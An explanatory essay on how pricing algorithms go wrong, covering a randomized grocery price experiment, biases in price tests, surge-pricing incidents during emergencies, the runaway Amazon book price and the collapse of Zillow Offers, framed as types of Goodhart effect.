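*Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) reports on a 35-week experiment that began in July 2019 at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. It covered 409 products in nine categories, including cheese, pasta, sweets and facial tissues. About once a week in 82 test stores, a pricing company either left each product's price alone or multiplied it by a random number, initially between 0.8 and 1.2. This produced 389,890 random prices. For comparison, another 34 stores in a different market kept the chain's usual prices.

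Bray and colleagues used the sales to estimate price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity sold for a 1 per cent rise in price. At an elasticity of −2, for example, a 1 per cent rise loses about 2 per cent of sales. Their average estimates were:

| Stores | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 82 test stores | −2.05 (usual prices) | −0.34 (random prices) |
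| 34 comparison stores | −1.63 (usual prices) | −1.97 (usual prices) |

The estimate moved towards zero by 1.71 in the test stores and away from zero by 0.34 in the others, so Bray and colleagues put the error in the ordinary estimates at 2.05. The gap appeared in all nine categories.

Before the experiment, 93 per cent of price changes were temporary promotions. Adjusting for promotions reduced the gap to 0.89, but neither this nor any of the standard statistical remedies, such as using only the price changes that followed a change in wholesale cost, closed it. Bray and colleagues suggest that stores may lower prices just as shoppers become more price-sensitive, or may move a product to an eye-level shelf when they discount it. They admit these explanations are speculative.

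A pricing program would make opposite decisions with the two figures. Suppose it evaluates a 20 per cent price cut and treats elasticity as the same at every price. With an elasticity of −1.97, it forecasts 55 per cent more units and 24 per cent more revenue. If the true elasticity is −0.34, the cut sells only 8 per cent more units and revenue falls by 14 per cent. If shelf position or timing explains the gap, this is a causal Goodhart effect, because the program changes the price without the other changes that used to accompany it and raise sales.

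### Two reviewers' doubts

Two reviewers questioned the result in The Unjournal's 2026 public evaluation of the paper, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. Lars Roemheld, who has studied price tests at the online retailer Zalando, argued that an elasticity of −0.34 implies implausibly high profits. If a grocer raised prices by 20 per cent and sold only 7 per cent fewer units, its revenue would rise by about 12 per cent. Kroger, a chain similar to the one in the experiment, keeps 2 to 3 per cent of its revenue as net profit. Roemheld calculates that such a price rise could increase that margin to between 13 and 15 per cent, and asks why no grocer has done this.

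He suggests several ways the experiment could have understated shoppers' sensitivity to price. Staff may not have put up every random price. Shoppers may have missed price cuts that had no promotional sign, and cheap items may have sold out. Random rises and falls would also roughly cancel out over a full basket, so a shopper might see no reason to go elsewhere.

Missing price tags are probably not the main explanation, because Bray and colleagues used the stores' transaction records to calculate the prices customers paid. The point about baskets is harder to dismiss, but it also weakens Roemheld's own calculation, which applies an elasticity measured on individual products to a price rise across the whole shop. Such a rise would give customers a much better reason to leave. Bray and colleagues cite an experiment from 1994 that changed prices for entire categories, held them for more than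 forty weeks and found an elasticity of about −0.33, but even that experiment did not make the whole shop more expensive.

Thin margins are also hard to reconcile with the ordinary estimate. In the simplest pricing model, the most profitable gross margin is 1 divided by the size of the elasticity. An elasticity of −1.97 implies a margin of 51 per cent, about twice the 20 to 25 per cent that Roemheld reports for Kroger. A margin of 25 per cent would require an elasticity of −4. Bray and colleagues think the simple model leaves out two reasons to keep grocery prices low: cheap products attract customers who then buy other things, and a customer who leaves over a high price may never come back.

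The anonymous second reviewer objected to the word "bias" because the experiment moved prices to new levels, where elasticity may differ, so part of the gap could come from a model that assumes constant elasticity. The reviewer doubted, however, that price levels could explain such a large gap. Bray and colleagues had already estimated elasticity separately for high and low prices and for large and small changes, with similar results. They list these checks in the abstract of a later version, *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities*, whose title no longer includes "cannot". The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary records exaggerate price sensitivity at this chain, but weaker evidence that −0.34 would hold for a general price rise.

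### From a causal error to an extremal one

A program that received the experimental figure could do more damage than one that kept the wrong figure. Suppose a jar of pasta sauce costs a shop $3 and sells for $4, and the shop sells 100 jars a week. If elasticity is constant and more negative than −1, profit is highest at a price of

cost × e / (e − 1),

where e is the elasticity without its minus sign. With an elasticity of −1.97, the program charges about $6.10. With an elasticity between 0 and −1, each increase loses proportionally fewer sales than it adds to the price, so forecast profit never stops rising. At −0.34, the forecasts are:

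| Price | Jars sold per week | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 100 | $100 |
| $6 | 87 | $261 |
| $40 | 46 | $1,691 |
| $400 | 21 | $8,294 |

The pricing company designed its random prices to stay fairly close to the usual ones, and some products also had fixed limits. The experiment therefore shows how shoppers respond near familiar prices, not at extreme ones such as $400 for pasta sauce, which nobody would pay. The program applies the measured response to prices that no shopper has seen, so removing the causal error has led to an extremal one.

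The assumption of constant elasticity was just as false before the experiment, but the confounded estimate happened to limit how far the program would raise the price. When Bray and colleagues adjusted for promotions, their ordinary estimate for the comparison stores was −1.08, at which the formula gives a price of $40.50. A program could therefore reach an absurd price without any experiment, because its analysts had removed part of the confounding.

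### Sales today that cost sales later

Even at familiar prices, a test can measure this month's sales correctly and miss the effect on later orders. Anderson and Simester (2010), in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, followed more than 50,000 customers of a retailer for 28 months to see how people react when a firm cuts the price of something they have already bought. The retailer sent out two versions of a catalogue. Roberto (2012) reports in *how to anger your best customers* that one version offered 36 items at an average of 62 per cent off and the other at 34 per cent off. Customers who had paid full price and then received the deeper discounts placed 14.8 per cent fewer orders afterwards.

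Many customers stopped buying anything from the firm, including products that had not been on sale. The most valuable customers, who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, reacted most strongly, and revenue from them fell by an average of more than $90 each. Anderson and Simester estimate that the reaction cost the firm about $155,000 in profit, and they found the same pattern at a second firm that sold different products. A program that evaluated the deeper discounts by orders from that catalogue would not have counted any of these losses.

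In three other catalogue experiments by Anderson and Simester, deeper discounts led first-time customers to buy more in future and established customers to buy less. The same promotion could therefore raise later sales at a new shop and lower them at an old one, even if both sold the same amount during the promotion.

A more recent experiment shows how long such a reversal can take to appear. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) randomly assigned trial subscription offers to 1.4 million readers who reached a European newspaper's paywall. Some trials became paid subscriptions automatically, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (nothing or €0.99).

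Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35 per cent. After the trials ended, however, readers who had been offered automatic renewal at first spent 20 to 38 per cent more days as subscribers, because many forgot to cancel. This advantage shrank and, after a year, reversed. Over the whole period, these readers were 23 per cent less likely ever to become paying subscribers. A newspaper that measured only the share of trial subscribers who went on to pay for at least a month would have found it 1,200 per cent higher with automatic renewal. The experiment is mainly about contract terms, and Miller and colleagues did not find a similar reversal when they varied the trial's price or length.

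Customers may also need time to change their habits. In *Long-Run Price Elasticities and Mechanisms*, Buchsbaum used lasting, non-experimental differences in household electricity prices to estimate an elasticity of −0.36 in the short run and −2.4 in the long run. With those figures, a 10 per cent price rise would increase revenue by about 6 per cent at first but eventually reduce it by about 12 per cent. His long-run figure is unusually large, however. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026), a review of many studies, gives preferred estimates of −0.16 in the short run and −0.38 in the long run after correcting for bias. With these estimates, the price rise would still increase revenue years later.

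Bray and colleagues looked for a delayed response in the grocery experiment and found none, even where a price had stayed nearly constant for twelve weeks. But only 3 per cent of the random prices lasted that long, and twelve weeks may be too short for a household to change its regular supermarket. How long a test needs to run evidently depends on the product and on what customers can do about a higher price.

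### Is erosion causal or extremal?

Erosion of demand fits the causal type better, although none of these experimenters uses Goodhart's vocabulary. As with the hotel that used deep discounts to attract early bookings, revenue rises even if customers are no more satisfied. Here the discount also drives customers away, which merely selecting past weeks with high revenue would not do. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model for such cases, by contrast, the intervention leaves the goal unchanged.

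A seller could know exactly how a discount affects this week's revenue and still choose one that lowers lasting profit. This is a causal failure because the seller's goal is lasting profit, and it doesn't know how the discount affects that. If it did, it would not choose the discount.

The extremal label may still fit if customers tolerate a discount of 34 per cent and start to feel cheated only at some point between 34 and 62 per cent. The catalogue experiment compared only two average discounts, so it cannot show whether the reaction grows gradually or starts at a threshold.

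Subscription Insider's *The Reason You Give for a Price Increase Can Affect Churn* (2026) describes a ten-month trial with more than 1,600 customers of a Canadian self-storage company. When the company explained a price increase by market conditions, 29.5 per cent fewer customers left than when it gave no reason. Explanations based on higher costs or better service made little difference. These results suggest that customers respond to more than the size of an increase, so a boundary at a particular price cannot fully explain why they leave.

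The two labels also suggest different tests. A seller can discover demand eroding at familiar prices by running the same test for longer. But as with the bent demand line, a longer test cannot reveal a collapse at prices above those tested.

### When one test price affects another

Price tests can also mislead because customers compare the products in them. Online retailers commonly change the prices of some products and use similar products as the comparison group. They do this because charging customers different prices for the same product creates legal and public-relations problems, according to *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments* (Roemheld and Rao, 2024).

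Suppose a shop sells two similar jackets at €100 each and sells 100 of each. It cuts the price of the first to €80. Sales of that jacket rise to 140, but 20 of the extra buyers would otherwise have bought the second jacket, whose sales fall to 80. The test compares the first jacket's revenue of €11,200 with the second's €8,000 and shows a gain of 40 per cent. If the shop then cuts both prices to €80, buyers can no longer get a lower price by switching jackets. Each jacket sells 120 and brings in €9,600, 4 per cent less than before the test.

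Roemheld and Rao measured this effect, called interference, by testing the same pricing change in two ways. When they assigned individual articles at random, the estimated commercial effect was 61 per cent in one country and 62 per cent in another. When they assigned groups of similar articles together, so that close substitutes had the same treatment, the estimates fell to 41 and 35 per cent. Those lower estimates are probably still too high, because in data from a large European online retailer, one in three customers looked at articles from both sides of the test even when the groups were broad.

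In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) show mathematically that such a test can get the direction of the effect on profit wrong. In their model, the mistake always favours low prices. A test may show a loss from a price rise that would be profitable, but never a gain from one that would lose money. They fitted the model to published estimates for Airbnb in large American cities and found that every market was susceptible to this mistake. When the seller puts exactly half of its products in each group, a correction can remove the bias if the model's assumptions hold.

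Some sellers avoid this problem by switching one product's price back and forth. But customers who notice the pattern may wait for the lower price. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) works out how much this distorts the result. Suppose that each €1 off a €50 product really adds 10 sales a day, and that the seller charges €49 on a random half of days. Suppose also that customers value a saving tomorrow at 80 per cent of the same saving today.

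On a €50 day, everyone who values the product at between €50 and €52 waits, although they would buy it if the price were always €50. Same-day sales are therefore 30 higher on €49 days than on €50 days, and the seller estimates that demand is three times as sensitive to price as it really is. If the seller cannot distinguish new customers from those who waited, the estimate is six times the true value.

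Running the test for longer does not help, because the same sales could come from patient customers who care little about price or impatient ones who care a lot. Wu and colleagues solve this problem by adding a third price. Suppose the seller charges €50 on half of the days, €49 on a quarter and €48 on the remaining quarter. Same-day sales are 30 higher at €49 than at €50, and 20 higher at €48 than at €49. If no customers waited for a lower price, the two gaps would be nearly equal, so the difference of 10 comes from waiting. Subtracting it from the smaller gap gives 10, the correct answer. The method needs small price changes and plenty of data, and with few sales the ordinary estimate may still be closer to the truth.

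Interference and waiting both resemble causal Goodhart. A program that keeps the highest-scoring prices will favour cuts that take sales from the seller's other products or from its own full-price days. The score then rises because of the test's design, with little or no benefit to the business.

### Correcting the winner's score

Noise adds a regressional error to these causal ones whenever a seller tests several prices and keeps the winner. *Valuing Winners* distinguishes three quantities that a seller might care about. Suppose two prices have true weekly profits of 100 and 104, but a test estimates 110 and 107. The seller picks the first price. The estimate of 110 is 10 above that price's true profit and 6 above the best price's true profit. The difference of 4 is the regret, the weekly profit the seller gives up by choosing the wrong price.

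When the options in the simulations were almost equally good, the best method was to choose an option using one part of the data and measure it using the other, then swap the parts and repeat. When one option was much better than the others, the raw score was more accurate than the corrected ones. The raw scores from the full data also worked well for choosing an option. A correction can be harmful if it makes the estimate so uncertain that the firm rejects a price that is better than its current one.

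These methods correct for luck but would do little about interference. The gaps between Roemheld and Rao's two designs were about six times the statistical uncertainty, far too large to be due to chance. A retailer could correct the 61 per cent estimate for the selection of lucky winners and still expect much more than the pricing change would deliver.

### Customers who find out

Randomising customers instead of products would prevent much of the interference between products, because each person would see only one set of prices. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, ran such tests. According to Durbin and D'Innocenzio, a 2025 investigation by Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups found that shoppers saw different prices for identical products at the same stores. Instacart said it assigned shoppers to groups at random and did not use their personal information. It later ended the tests.

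Random assignment makes a price test statistically reliable, but it also means that some customers pay more than others purely by chance. In Anderson and Simester's study, customers reacted badly to a lower price offered after their purchase, and some may react at least as badly to learning that a neighbour paid less on the same day. The test may not reveal this reaction, because press coverage reaches customers in both groups, and if both start to buy less, the difference between them can stay the same.

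The reaction extends to companies that may not be running experiments. In 2026, Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft use algorithmic pricing to charge consumers very different fares for the same rides. Durbin and D'Innocenzio point out that different prices don't prove a company has used personal data. Customers usually can't tell whether it has.

American regulators have concentrated on personal data. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed an enforcement policy warning businesses that they may break consumer protection law if they use personal data to set individual prices without disclosing it. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have gone further and restricted the use of shoppers' data to set individual prices. The Maryland and New Jersey laws focus on groceries and exempt certain loyalty discounts and other promotions, while Connecticut's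 covers a broader range of shops. A test that assigns prices purely at random needs no personal data, so it may fall outside these rules even though Instacart's shoppers objected to the result.

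## Incident reports: extreme prices in emergencies and runaway repricing

Instacart's shoppers objected to price differences that came from random assignment. Customers have also objected to high prices in emergencies, when the cause was obvious: many people suddenly needed to leave the same place. The software was usually working as its designers intended, by raising prices during a shortage.

### The Sydney siege

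On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. Police told people to leave the area, and NZ Herald reported that demand for Uber rides then exceeded the supply of cars. Surge pricing started automatically. According to CNNMoney, fares reportedly reached four times their earlier level. The Conversation's *How does Uber's surge pricing work* put the minimum fare at A$100.

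Uber first defended the increase on Twitter, arguing that higher fares would bring more drivers to the area. Within an hour, it offered free rides and refunds. Three people, including the gunman, died in the siege (The New Daily, *Uber says sorry for siege price hike*, 2014). In *An Apology*, which Uber published on 23 December, Curran (2014) called the failure to stop surge pricing immediately "the wrong decision". Curran added that no rider ended up paying to leave the city centre on the day of the siege and that Uber refunded all the higher fares in full.

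A siege, a concert and a rainstorm can all cause the same shortage of cars, so a program that measures only the shortage treats them alike. The program caused the original increase, but Uber's staff then chose to keep it, and they evidently knew about the siege when they defended the fares.

### The American cap

Uber already had an emergency policy in the United States. Its prices had doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* describes a three-year deal that Uber reached in July 2014 with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to limit fares during "abnormal disruptions of the market", a phrase from the state's law against excessive prices in a crisis. Uber also promised a national policy, but did not apply it in Sydney five months later.

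The cap keeps emergency prices below those of the three most expensive non-emergency days in the previous two months, according to VentureBeat's *Under legal pressure, Uber moves to cap its prices during emergencies*. If fares peaked at 4, 3.5 and 3 times the normal rate on those three days, and at 2.8 times on the next most expensive day, the cap would be 2.8 times the normal rate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard* reported that this was Uber's actual limit in New York during a blizzard in January 2015.

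This formula keeps emergency fares within a range that riders have recently paid on busy days. But customers may object to a price during an attack that they would accept on a Saturday night. *Uber Slammed for Surge Prices After New York City Bombing* (Roberts, 2016) reports that fares nearly doubled and riders complained on social media after a bomb injured dozens of people in New York's Chelsea neighbourhood in September 2016. The blizzard limit would not have prevented this increase, since a doubled fare is well below it.

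The same was true in London on 3 June 2017, when attackers killed eight people around London Bridge. One user posted a fare of 2.1 times the normal rate. Uber's London manager said the company suspended surge pricing at about 10.50 pm. *Uber Criticized for Surge Pricing During London Attack* (John, 2017) describes this as nearly an hour after the attack began. Some users claimed higher prices lasted past midnight, according to ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack*. Uber made rides from the affected area free.

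### Finding out that there is an emergency

A cap also has no effect until someone activates it. When a gunman shot ten people at a Brooklyn subway station in April 2022, Uber already had a round-the-clock security centre and a policy of capping fares immediately in major emergencies. *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022) reports that fares still rose after the city sent alerts telling people to avoid the area. Uber then switched off surge pricing in the neighbourhood, capped fares across the city and promised refunds for unintended charges. Lyft also adjusted some fares afterwards.

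On 8 March 2023, a radio failure stopped every train in Sydney for 90 minutes and stranded 250,000 commuters. The New Daily (2023) reports that Uber's surge pricing ran from 2.45 pm until 3.45 pm, when the company imposed a cap. The trains received the all-clear just after 4 pm. Uber said the state transport agency had alerted it to earlier city-wide problems but not to this one. Uber refunded what riders had paid above the cap, a less generous policy than in 2014.

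One stranded commuter posted a fare of A$216 for a trip that usually cost A$20. Newspapers also reported fares of up to A$500 for trips that usually cost about A$40, but that comparison may exaggerate the increase. Triple M's *Uber To Issue Refunds Following Price Surge During Sydney Train Outage* describes one A$500 trip from the city centre to Mount Annan, on Sydney's outer edge, which would normally cost much more than A$40.

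The New South Wales government responded by connecting Uber's regional security centre directly to the state's Transport Management Centre, which handles transport incidents. Startup Daily's *NSW strikes deal with Uber to limit surge pricing* reported the agreement on 1 June 2023. According to the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*, Uber limits surge pricing until alternative transport is in place and demand falls. Some surge pricing remains to attract drivers.

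A rail dispute and severe storms tested the arrangement in January 2025. Packer's *'Not fair': Uber fare prices double as trains cancelled amid rail dispute* describes two days when the cap was active, yet the fare for one trip rose from A$18 to A$38 and another from A$14 to A$35. These increases were far smaller than some in 2023, but the disruption was also less complete, with dozens or hundreds of services cancelled rather than all of them. Uber would not disclose the cap, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference it made.

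### Airfares before Irma and Milton

Airlines' pricing software has caused similar complaints before hurricanes, even though airlines have days of warning. Before Hurricane Irma reached Florida in September 2017, a traveller posted that the fare for a Delta flight from Miami to Phoenix had risen from $547 to $3,258 on the booking site Expedia. Delta told the Los Angeles Times that it could not speak for Expedia's prices, and that it had begun disabling the algorithm that raises fares as seats run out. The traveller later bought a much cheaper ticket by phone.

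Another widely shared screenshot showed a United fare of $6,785 from Miami to Colorado. United said this was a first-class fare mistakenly shown as economy. According to Silk, a travel columnist, the airline also said that switching to larger planes had caused a computer error. The fare was a mistake, though it looked like ruthless optimisation.

Most of the other high fares seem to have been normal for late bookings. The fare-tracking company Hopper found that one-way fares from three Florida cities to New York were virtually the same on 7 September as on 24 August, although fares before the storm rose more steeply close to departure. In CBS News' *Airfares didn't have to spike ahead of Irma*, the airline consultant Samuel Engel pointed out that the seats airlines hold back for late, full-fare customers typically go to business travellers. Before a hurricane, many late customers are families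 trying to get out.

Airlines eventually capped fares, at $99 on some JetBlue and American flights and $399 at Delta and United. Engel suggested changing the software's settings as soon as a storm's path becomes clear. Silk proposed suspending the usual last-minute prices once officials start planning mandatory evacuations. Both considered such changes good business and good citizenship.

By the time of Hurricane Milton in October 2024, some airlines were acting earlier. United told Skift that on the Sunday, two days before Tampa's airport closed, it had begun capping fares at $500. A screenshot of United fares as high as $2,351 still spread online, but ABC News' *Airlines say they're capping fares in the hurricane's path* found that none of the flights took off, because all were scheduled for after the closure. The itinerary also included two connections. After an airline's website crashed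 and came back, another traveller saw one-way tickets to New York on available flights go from about $200 to $750 within seconds.

### India, December 2025

A more recent case shows that prices software builds from many parts can be hard to cap. IndiGo, an airline with about 65 per cent of the Indian market, cancelled at least 2,000 flights in the first days of December 2025, according to DW. Its passengers turned to competitors with far fewer seats. The Pioneer's *Centre slams brakes on soaring airfares amid chaos* found from the airlines' websites that economy tickets that normally cost 5,000 to 8,000 rupees had risen to between 30,000 and 82,000, and that a one-stop ticket from Kolkata to Mumbai had reached 90,000.

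Air India (2025) said that from 4 December it had capped economy fares on non-stop domestic flights so that its pricing software could not raise them in response to the shortage. Screenshots of very high fares continued to circulate. NDTV's *Air India caps economy fares on non-stop domestic flights since December 4* quotes a post in which the airline replied that these fares were for trips with one or two stops or mixed cabins, and that capping every combination was not technically possible.

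On 6 December the government ordered every airline to cap fares. Kerala Kaumudi's *IndiGo crisis* (2025) lists the limits:

| Distance | Maximum fare (rupees) |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 km | 7,500 |
| Up to 1,000 km | 12,000 |
| Up to 1,500 km | 15,000 |
| More than 1,500 km | 18,000 |

The order's limits were not based on a published formula, unlike those in New York's agreement with Uber, according to Business Today's *Inflation, capacity and crisis* (2025).

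### The economists' defence

Many economists argue that high fares during a shortage help passengers, because they attract drivers and leave scarce rides to those who value them most. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, illustrates this with two nights in New York. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Uber gave Nosko, a University of Chicago economist, access to its data but did not pay him.

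After a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in March 2015, four times as many people as usual opened the app nearby. Fares rose to as much as 1.8 times the normal rate, and the number of drivers in the area rose to as much as twice the usual level. The average wait was 2.6 minutes, and the share of requests that ended in a ride did not fall. Some people closed the app after seeing the price, so requests rose less than the number of people opening it.

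The previous New Year's Eve, a technical fault had switched off surge pricing across the city for 26 minutes from 1.24 am. Fares dropped from 2.7 times the normal rate to the normal rate, waits lengthened and many requests failed. The size of the effect is unclear. Hall and colleagues state in their abstract that 25 per cent of requests went unfulfilled, but in the body of the paper they write that most riders "were left without a ride at all". They do not reconcile the two statements, which may refer to different stretches of the night.

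The outage was accidental, so it provides a better comparison than two ordinary nights would. But the fault also stopped Uber from recording how many drivers were available, so the study cannot show that drivers went home. Hall and colleagues concede that drivers may have gone to the concert because they expected passengers, not because of the higher fares. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* offers better evidence on this point. It examines a fault that hid the surge-price map from some drivers in ten cities, and estimates that seeing the map accounted for between 10 and 60 per cent of drivers' decisions about where to go.

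*Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) estimates the overall effect with a model of riders, drivers and how they are matched. Compared with a uniform price set by Uber, surge pricing gains riders $3.57 for every $100 of fares, while drivers lose $0.98 and Uber's current profits fall by $0.50. Riders at all income levels gain, and drivers who work long hours lose the most. Castillo is an academic, but he too relied on Uber's data.

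An earlier version, Castillo (2020), gives more detail about the mechanism, using about half a million trips in Houston in spring 2017, when Uber had no ride-hailing competitor there. With a uniform price, rides during a shortage go to whoever is near a driver. Surge pricing gives them to people willing to pay more and shortens everyone's wait. It also lets Uber charge less on average. When drivers are scarce, the matching of riders to cars breaks down, so a uniform price that is too low does more damage than one that is too high, and Uber would have to set it fairly high. The earlier version put the riders' gain at $6.97 per $100, almost twice the final estimate, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on modelling choices.

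### Do emergencies change the relationship?

All of this evidence comes from ordinary weeks or predictable busy nights, and an emergency can weaken both parts of the defence. People with no other way home are less likely to turn down a ride because of its price. In a 2026 review, *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, a different Jonathan Hall reports that demand is much less sensitive to price in neighbourhoods with poor public transport and few cars. When every train stops, people in much of a city have similarly few alternatives.

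Suppose requests must fall by 40 per cent to match the available drivers. If the price elasticity is −0.5 at every price, a fare of 2.8 times the normal rate is enough. If the elasticity is −0.25, the fare must rise to 7.7 times normal. But if enough extra drivers arrive that requests need to fall by only 20 per cent, 2.4 times is enough even with the lower elasticity. The defence therefore depends on whether drivers can and will come. During a rail failure they probably can, but roadblocks or fear may keep them away from a siege. Curran's apology does not include the number of drivers who responded in Sydney.

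The argument that high prices increase supply is weaker for airlines. Uber's drivers decide for themselves whether to work, whereas an airline sets both its fares and its flights. Before Irma, United added 11 flights from southern Florida at an average fare of $285, so it did not need to charge $3,000 to add flights. A shortage of planes would still leave it with too few seats.

Willingness to pay also becomes a worse guide to who should get a ride. Someone who refuses a high fare on a normal night may walk or wait, but during an attack that person may be frightened and have less money than the riders who accept. Free rides do not fully solve this problem, because people making unimportant trips compete for the same cars. A company could instead pay drivers the surge rate, charge riders the normal fare and cover the difference. That would keep the incentive for drivers, but the company would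 need another way to decide who rides first.

Extremal Goodhart describes these cases reasonably well, although none of the studies or incident reports uses the term. The proxy is closer to a balance between requests and available drivers than to revenue, since Castillo finds that surge pricing slightly reduces Uber's current profits. On ordinary nights, achieving that balance gives riders reliable service and brings them back, but during a siege the program can achieve it while customers conclude that the company is exploiting them. Airlines similarly rely on a link between booking late and travelling on business, which does not hold before a hurricane.

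This is a regime change only in a looser sense than Manheim and Garrabrant's, because an outside event (the siege, the rail failure or the storm) moved the system across the boundary. No particular price marks that boundary. Riders in London protested at 2.1 times the normal fare, less than New Yorkers had paid on New Year's Eve just before the outage. A fare cap can reduce the harm, but recognising the change requires information beyond fares and ride requests.

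The causal label could also apply if Uber misjudged how high fares affect customers' loyalty, as the catalogue retailer did with its discounts. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether the same fare drives away more customers in an emergency than on a busy Saturday. The incident reports record anger, refunds and political pressure, but not how many riders left. The extremal label therefore rests on the plausible assumption that emergencies make customers less forgiving.

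A company can cap fares in rare emergencies and keep most of the benefit of surge pricing that Castillo measures, because that benefit comes from ordinary weeks. Some economists might still deny that surge pricing failed if it got more people out of danger.

### The $23,698,655.93 book

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon reached a far more extreme price without any emergency or shortage. The biologist Eisen (2011) describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

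Eisen watched the page and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

an increase of about 27 per cent. Prices doubled roughly every three days. When someone finally intervened, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's to $134.97. If bordeebook had started at that price, the same rules would have produced the following:

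| Rounds completed | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $135 |
| 10 | $1,455 |
| 20 | $15,700 |
| 30 | $169,000 |
| 40 | $1.8 million |
| 50 | $19.7 million |

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, eight rounds after Eisen had seen it at $3,536,675.57.

Each rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a margin. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011), a bookseller's account, suggests that some sellers charge more than their competitors for a different reason, to imply that their copy is better.

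The product of the two multipliers determines whether prices rise or fall. With profnath's rule fixed, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent makes prices grow without limit. If both sellers had used 0.9983, prices would have fallen by about 0.34 per cent a round and halved after roughly 200 rounds. Gregory reports that this kind of decline is the more common result, and that it leaves many used books on sale for a penny, with sellers profiting from the shipping charge.

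The rules raised the price by the same percentage at $100 as at $10 million, so the case is not extremal, even though the price ended up far from normal. Eisen and his friends did discuss how someone could profit from such predictable prices, but neither seller exploited the other, so the case is not adversarial either.

Causal Goodhart is a closer match. Each seller used the other's price to estimate what the book was worth, which is reasonable if the competitor knows the market. But once each price depended on the other, the sellers were reacting to the effects of their own earlier changes, so a rise no longer showed that anyone valued the book more.

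Neither program, however, was optimising anything. Both applied fixed multipliers and did not check whether the results increased sales or profit. There was therefore no Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, and the incident is best described as a failure of interaction between two programs. It also involved an error, since Eisen notes that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. If profnath's price had been fixed, bordeebook's rule would have produced only a 27 per cent markup. If bordeebook's rule had included a ceiling of $200, its price would have stopped there and profnath's at $199.66.

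## Incident report: Zillow Offers and the difficulty of choosing one label

Zillow Offers lost hundreds of millions of dollars buying and reselling homes in 2021, and observers still disagree about what went wrong. A price ceiling would have stopped the book's runaway price, but Zillow Offers had no such obvious remedy. Some evidence supports each of the four types of Goodhart effect. Court records also suggest a simpler explanation, that managers raised the offers to buy more homes.

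### How Zillow priced a home

Zillow, which runs an American property website, has published automatic estimates of home values, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it began buying homes itself, starting in Phoenix, according to WIRED's *Why Zillow Couldn't Make Algorithmic House Pricing Work* (2021). It paid owners in cash, renovated the homes and resold them. The property trade calls such companies iBuyers, short for "instant buyers". They usually offer less than an ordinary buyer would, but the sale is quick and certain.

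Zillow's shareholders later sued the company, and the 2022 *Order* from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington describes how Zillow set its offers. An owner who liked the Zestimate asked the company for a bid. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and computer models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow started using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, without the expert.

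Zillow used its forecast of a home's resale price as a proxy for what the home would sell for. It aimed to make a steady profit on a very large number of homes, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, wanted to buy and sell 5,000 a month by 2024. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* quotes him as later saying that Zillow had hoped to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". A market maker buys from people in a hurry and resells for slightly more, without betting on where prices will go.

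### Growth and closure in 2021

Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third, according to the shareholders' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter. In mid-October, Zillow stopped making new offers for the rest of the year, blaming a backlog of renovations.

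On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about 25 per cent of its workforce. Barton explained that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Michigan Public reported that Zillow had 6,400 employees, which would mean roughly 1,600 job losses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) gave a figure of 8,000 employees, which would mean about 2,000.

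Published figures for the loss also disagree, mainly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $304 million | Third-quarter write-down of homes that Zillow expected to resell for less than it had paid |
| $422 million | Third-quarter loss before tax of the division that included Zillow Offers |
| $544–569 million | The write-down plus the further losses Zillow expected in the fourth quarter |
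| $881 million | Loss on home-buying for the whole of 2021 |

The full-year figure comes from Full Stack Economics and the others from Zillow Group's announcement. Michigan Public presented the write-down as the programme's loss for the quarter, but the write-down excludes the programme's other costs. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reported a third-quarter charge of $540 million, which seems to include the losses expected in the fourth quarter. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a business school case, puts the losses at roughly $500 million.

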